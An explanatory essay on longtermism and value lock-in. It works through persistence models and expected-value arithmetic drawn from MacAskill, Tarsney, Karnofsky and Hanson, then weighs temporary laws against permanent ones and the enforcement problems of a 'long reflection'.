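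Even human extinction might matter less in the long run than it seems. MacAskill thinks another species would probably rebuild civilisation and gives roughly even odds that, if none did, aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If both chances were 50%, another civilisation would replace ours 75% of the time. If that civilisation were as good as ours, preventing human extinction would do only a quarter as much good as it would if nothing replaced us.

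Which choice is better can depend on whether its effects last. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines that terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century with engineered diseases. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also make society more authoritarian and less diverse, which would make the future 5% less valuable at every later date. If a future without this government is worth 100, rejecting it is better, with an expected value of 99 compared with 95 for accepting it. But if the damage eventually fades, and every year of civilisation is worth the same, accepting the government is better as long as the damage lasts for less than a fifth of civilisation's life.

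An order can also have effects after it ends. Suppose every order is either good or bad, and another order eventually replaces it. If good orders have a 60% chance of a good successor and bad ones have a 40% chance, starting with a good order rather than a bad one makes the next order 20 percentage points more likely to be good. By the fifth successor, the difference is only 0.03 points. But if the chances are 99% and 1%, perhaps because each order educates the people who establish the next, the difference is still 13 points at the hundredth successor.

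Tarsney mentions a case in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* in which the expected effect of an improvement never fades. A society's moral values get one step better or one step worse in each period, with equal probability. Raising them by one step now leaves their expected level one step higher at every later date, even though the values keep changing. The expected gain lasts only if nothing pulls the values back towards some usual level. If 1% of the remaining gain disappeared in each period, less than half of it would be left after 70 periods.

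MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, which is a measure of how widely the possible values are spread around their average. Even if he is right, the order could still change many times after that. For example, if the future's value were the sum of three unrelated and equally uncertain things, settling one would remove a third of the variance and leave the other two open.

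The figure is MacAskill's personal judgement rather than the result of a model, and he says he isn't confident that the events behind it will happen. If each new order erased nearly all the effects of the one before, the true figure would be far lower, except for the part that comes from extinction.

### When later events cancel earlier ones

Tarsney's paper is about longtermism, the view that we should choose our most important actions mainly for their effects on the far future. He considers actions that aim to put the world into a better state and keep it there. Such an action can eventually stop making a difference in two ways. For example, if a country abolishes slavery, a coup might bring slavery back, or the country might have abolished it 20 years later anyway.

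If events of either kind happen at an average rate of r a year, the probability that the action still makes a difference after t years is e^(−rt), and its effect lasts 1/r years on average. At a rate of one event per 1,000 years, the average is 1,000 years.

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the rate is really one in a billion. This adds ten million years to the expected duration, about 10,000 times as much as the other 99% contributes. The effect would still more likely than not be gone within about 700 years. But if it did last 10,000 years, the lower rate would by then be over 99% likely. (The ten million years assume that civilisation can outlast the Earth. If we stop counting after 500 million years, about the earliest date at which the Sun might make the planet uninhabitable, the figure falls to about four million.)

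The claim that no order is final therefore has a limited effect on this calculation. It implies that the rate at which orders end is above zero, but that rate could still be as low as one in a billion. To dismiss the far future as unimportant, someone would have to be very confident that orders end fairly soon and that their effects end with them.

Tarsney uses the model to compare spending $1 million on public health in poor countries with spending it on preventing extinction. The public health spending would give people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. For the other option, Tarsney assumes that if all of humanity worked only on preventing extinction for 1,000 years, its chance of surviving that long would rise by just one percentage point. On that assumption, $1 million raises the chance by two in 100 trillion.

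If people stay on Earth and together live six billion healthy years each year, a chance that small is worth 0.00012 healthy years annually. At that rate, reaching 10,000 healthy years would take about 83 million years, so preventing extinction is the better choice only if r is below about one in 83 million a year. If people instead spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time, and r only has to be below about one in 7,400 a year. Most of Tarsney's numbers are deliberately unfavourable to longtermism.

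Tarsney suspects that r is higher for reforms of institutions or values than for extinction. Later generations can undo a reform fairly easily, or adopt it themselves if earlier ones failed to. MacAskill's case for such reforms depends partly on AI-run institutions making some of them much harder to undo. If such institutions can't do that, preventing extinction probably remains the better way to affect the far future. Tarsney also sees some reason to plan for thousands or millions of years ahead rather than billions, though he thinks the case for this is far from conclusive.

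### Tiny chances and unknown signs

Nearly all of the ten million years in the example come from a possibility that has a 1% chance of being true. That alone isn't very worrying, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. Tarsney's comparison relies on much smaller chances. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that people settle space and, if they do, a one-in-1,000 chance that r is one in a million. Those chances are enough to make preventing extinction about 47 times as valuable as the health spending, but the $1 million still has only a two-in-100-trillion chance of saving humanity.

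Many people doubt that anyone should base decisions on chances like these. Tarsney suggests measuring the problem by ignoring the most extreme outcomes and seeing how large their combined probability must be before the better choice changes. It might be about one in a billion billion on pessimistic assumptions, and one in 100 million or more on optimistic ones. He considers the worry reasonable but doesn't think it defeats longtermism.

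It may also be unclear whether a lasting effect is good. A civilisation might survive for a billion years while its institutions and morals alternate between good and bad. If the good and bad periods balanced exactly, its survival would be worth nothing on average. Tarsney doubts that they would. An effect that lasts ten million years, with a 51% chance of being good and a 49% chance of being equally bad, would still be worth 200,000 good years on average.

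But this calculation requires knowing that the chance is 51% rather than 49%. If someone knows only that it is between 45% and 55%, the answer could be anywhere from a loss of a million good years to a gain of a million. More persistence widens that range without making it any clearer whether to expect a gain or a loss.

This problem seems especially serious for institutions. The founders of the United States gave every state two senators and ruled that no state could lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. In 1790, the largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest, and the ratio is now nearly 70 to 1. The founders made the rule last, but they could hardly have predicted its effects.

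### What if nothing lasts?

Karnofsky argues that this century could matter enormously even if lock-in were impossible. In his scenario, AI automates scientific research, and within decades digital people, misaligned AI or something equally unfamiliar runs the world. Billions of unpredictable years might follow, but this century would still be humans' last chance to shape the transition away from a world they run.

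That would make this century uniquely important for humans, but perhaps not for everyone who comes later. If digital people eventually handed over to successors, that transition might affect far more beings. Karnofsky says he cares more about drawing attention to a neglected problem than about whether this is the most important century.

He adds that an open future could be the most important thing this century produces. Suppose lock-in by governments, predictable competition and true dynamism are equally likely, and events this century determine which of them occurs. If the result is dynamism, later generations will make momentous choices, but only because people now prevented the other two outcomes. Preserving that openness now would matter less, though, if people could easily lose it in a few centuries.

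An order can be worth improving even if it doesn't last forever. One that governed eight billion people for 1,000 years would affect 100 billion lives of 80 years each, close to the number of people who have ever lived.

### Fix the rules, or keep revising them?

Someone who expects a lasting order to form soon has a strong reason to start working now to get its rules right. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, discusses who should control the first superintelligence, what rights AIs should have and how people should divide up the stars. Small details could matter, such as a clause that a new space treaty might include requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system for resources. Few governments would object today, because few expect it to matter soon.

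Voting systems show why first choices can be hard to undo. Researchers have known for decades about better methods than letting each voter name one candidate and electing whoever gets the most votes. But a new method would shift power, so those who win under the current one have little reason to adopt it.

Making a rule permanent is risky if the people who write it may be wrong. Suppose a proposed law on AI rights has a 70% chance of being good. If people make it permanent, it stays good or bad for as long as the order lasts. If they review it every 20 years, each review might have a 30% chance of replacing a bad law with a good one and a 10% chance of replacing a good law with a bad one. The law would then be good 75% of the time in the long run, slightly better than if it were permanent. If reviews replaced good laws with bad ones 15% of the time, the figure would fall to 67%, and making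 the law permanent would be better.

If every order eventually ends, a fixed rule does less good or harm, because it would probably end with the order that enforced it. The choice between these policies still depends on whether people in the future will be better at correcting mistakes than at making new ones.

MacAskill favours temporary commitments on questions that people don't yet know enough to decide well, such as AI rights and the use of space. Major new laws would expire unless people renewed them. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, is a successful example of temporary commitments. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The interim agreements made it easier to persuade countries other than the United States to join, because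 they were temporary.

Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years, because one generation had no right to bind the next. He got the number from mortality tables, which suggested that about half of the adults alive at any time would die within that time. If people stopped ageing, his method would no longer give a useful date. Calendar time might also be a poor measure in a society of very fast digital minds, for whom 19 years could feel like centuries. MacAskill suggests a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

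Renewing a temporary law can become routine. In 1689, the English Parliament passed a law on army discipline that lasted only a few months, so that no king could keep an army without Parliament's consent. Parliament has kept renewing such laws ever since, apart from a gap of a few years around 1700, and both the army and Parliament's control over it have become permanent.

Each renewal also gives someone an opportunity to make the arrangement permanent, and even a small chance of that happening each time adds up over many renewals. People could forbid permanent laws, but the ban would itself have to be permanent.

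### Waiting before irreversible choices

People who distrust present judgement and expect some choices to be irreversible might prefer to wait. The best-known proposal is a long reflection. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which describes it as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value. People would wait until then to decide whether to do something irreversible, such as spreading to the stars.

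Supporters of a long reflection disagree about how long it would take. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) quotes estimates from centuries to millions of years. MacAskill suggested perhaps a million years in 2018, but wrote of "many centuries" in his 2022 book. In Ord's version, humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe, then reflects, and finally fulfils its potential. So the proposal fits most naturally with the belief that there will be a last stage worth getting right.

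A long reflection would also have to be one of the most stable orders in history. To have even odds of lasting a million years, it would have to keep its risk of interruption below about 0.7 in a million per year. The longer a civilisation reflects, the more likely it is to be destroyed before it reaches the stars. If its chance of destruction were one in 100,000 each year, it would lose about 1% of its chance of reaching the stars by reflecting for 1,000 years, about 10% by reflecting for 10,000 years, and nearly all of it by reflecting for a million.

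Shorter delays are easier to justify, and they can help even if no order is final. MacAskill suggests postponing large-scale use of space resources, perhaps through an agreement that takes effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. He would also like to slow the rapid improvement of AI, which would delay many other irreversible choices at once. A country that slowed alone might lose its lead, but he thinks most leaders would want to avoid an economy that doubled every six months, because they could easily lose their own power.

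### Who would enforce the wait?

Any plan to keep the future open needs some rules that people can't easily abandon. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox" in a passage that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, because people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a much more complete lock-in of values. Without such rules, MacAskill argues, the ideologies that gained the most military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would suppress the others. He therefore wants to protect free speech, for example, so that better moral ideas can spread.

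The paradox is weaker than it sounds, because a ban on permanent rule by one group leaves much more open than such rule would. But someone has to interpret and enforce the ban. A government that could outlaw any movement likely to end free speech could also use that power against its critics.

Hanson's worry about central bodies that regulate competition also applies to a long reflection. A power strong enough to enforce one could easily cause the lock-in the reflection was meant to prevent, and he complains that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk. He also expects less benefit from the reflection, because he doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values in the past.

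Hanson explains in his 2021 post that enforcement would need so much power because many irreversible changes come from countless small choices in the same direction. Nobody decided to build modern cities around cars, for instance, but reversing that would now be enormously expensive. To prevent all such changes for centuries, a world government would have to interfere in ordinary life far more than it would to prevent nuclear war. People might also grow used to a static society and come to see it as ideal.

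The reflection might then be very hard to end. If ending it required the consent of 20 groups, and each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all 20 would agree only about 12% of the time. Requiring a simple majority would make it easier to end, but a majority could then end it too early.

Hanson's argument is strongest against a reflection that tries to stop every irreversible change. He accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and a temporary ban on settling other stars would come close to that. Cities, languages and governments could keep changing during the ban. But if small probes could be used to claim whole star systems, the enforcers would have to detect and stop every unauthorised launch, and a single body able to do that would already have great power over everyone else. Several countries could watch one another's launch sites instead, but then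 any of them could end the reflection by launching first.
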